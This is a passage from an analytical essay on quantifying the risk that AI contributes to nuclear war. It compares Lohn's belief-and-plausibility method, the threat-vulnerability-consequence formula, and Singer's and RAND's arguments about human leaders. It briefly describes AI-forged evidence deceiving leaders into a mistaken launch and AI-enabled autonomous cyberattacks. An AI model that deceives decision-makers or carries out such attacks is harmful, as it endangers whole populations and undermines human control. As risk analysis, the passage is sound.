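| An expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |
| A possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| A possible "concerned" expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

The sceptic and the concerned expert in the last two rows have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is. Nobody asked the participants in the original study about their ignorance, so Lohn can't tell whether this is what they meant. He proposes that whenever policymakers ask for a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

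These are good questions, but the arithmetic can also mislead. If you had seen only one side of Lohn's die and it was blank, his formula would put the probability of a star at zero, even though five sides were still unknown. Plausibility, by contrast, is close to 100% for almost anything we know nothing about, and Lohn warns that this may produce "alarmingly large" numbers.

The result also depends on how analysts combine opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3 or 4%, depending on the rule the analyst uses to handle their disagreement. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that his method, like probability, is an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". He thinks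 it is mainly useful for helping people explain a risk, and the example supports that modest claim better than it supports any particular number.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Governments often have to choose precautions without a reliable probability. The Federation of American Scientists recommends its formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence mainly for finding where to intervene. Polio vaccination, for example, made people less vulnerable and greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus. During the Cold War, hotlines made the superpowers less vulnerable to misunderstandings, and later arms treaties such as New START limited how much damage a war could do.

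The same approach works for AI attacks. Better control of AI agents reduces the threat. Separate networks and longer decision times reduce the vulnerability. Smaller nuclear arsenals reduce the consequence, and Vermeer recommends them because they would do so whether or not AI started the war. People don't need to agree on whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a million to take these measures, but they do need to agree on it to decide how much to spend.

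AI could also make all three factors worse at once. If it doubled each one, the risk would be eight times as high. A briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gives the example of cyberattacks, where AI reduces the time, cost and skill an attacker needs and can exploit human weaknesses on a large scale. It noted in May that fully autonomous operations remained limited, but the Hugging Face attack two months later made that less reassuring.

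The Federation cautions that the formula is a rule of thumb, because the three factors affect each other. For instance, if a government fixes one weakness, attackers may move to another. The formula therefore has the same problem as the four links and is unsuitable for calculating a precise risk.

### Do political decisions settle the matter?

The strategist Peter Singer argues in AI Frontiers that political leaders, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which is another reason to doubt estimates based on AI's abilities. He says leaders who wouldn't let an AI system choose a Supreme Court justice would certainly not let one choose nuclear war. Armies also have little need for AI in this role, because their nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned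 nuclear decisions.

RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion about war in general in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (November 2025). They thought AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a state will hand its nuclear weapons to a machine. It is weaker against routes that rely on deceiving or alarming people, because a leader's decision depends on what the leader believes. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader in a crisis has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack is under way, and would then launch half the time. The chance of a mistaken launch is 0.5%. If forged evidence raised the 1% to 3%, the chance of a mistaken launch would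 triple to 1.5%, even though the leader would be no more willing to start a war.

Singer largely accepts this. He thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to decide. He notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-made images and shared them online. He also says that hypersonic weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, could cut a leader's decision time to less than ten minutes. That may overstate the change, since infrared satellites can still detect the launch of the rocket carrying such a weapon, even if radars detect the weapon itself later.

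A reader of Singer's article asked whether a leader with access to the best adviser in history would really not consult it, "not even as one advisor among many". Singer argues convincingly that leaders won't blindly obey AI, but an adviser can influence a decision without being obeyed.

The concern about what leaders believe goes back at least to Geist and Lohn (2018). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. One concern raised in the interviews was that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The experts weren't a random sample and NTI didn't present their answers as a consensus, so the interviews support this mechanism but don't provide an estimate of how often it would lead to war.
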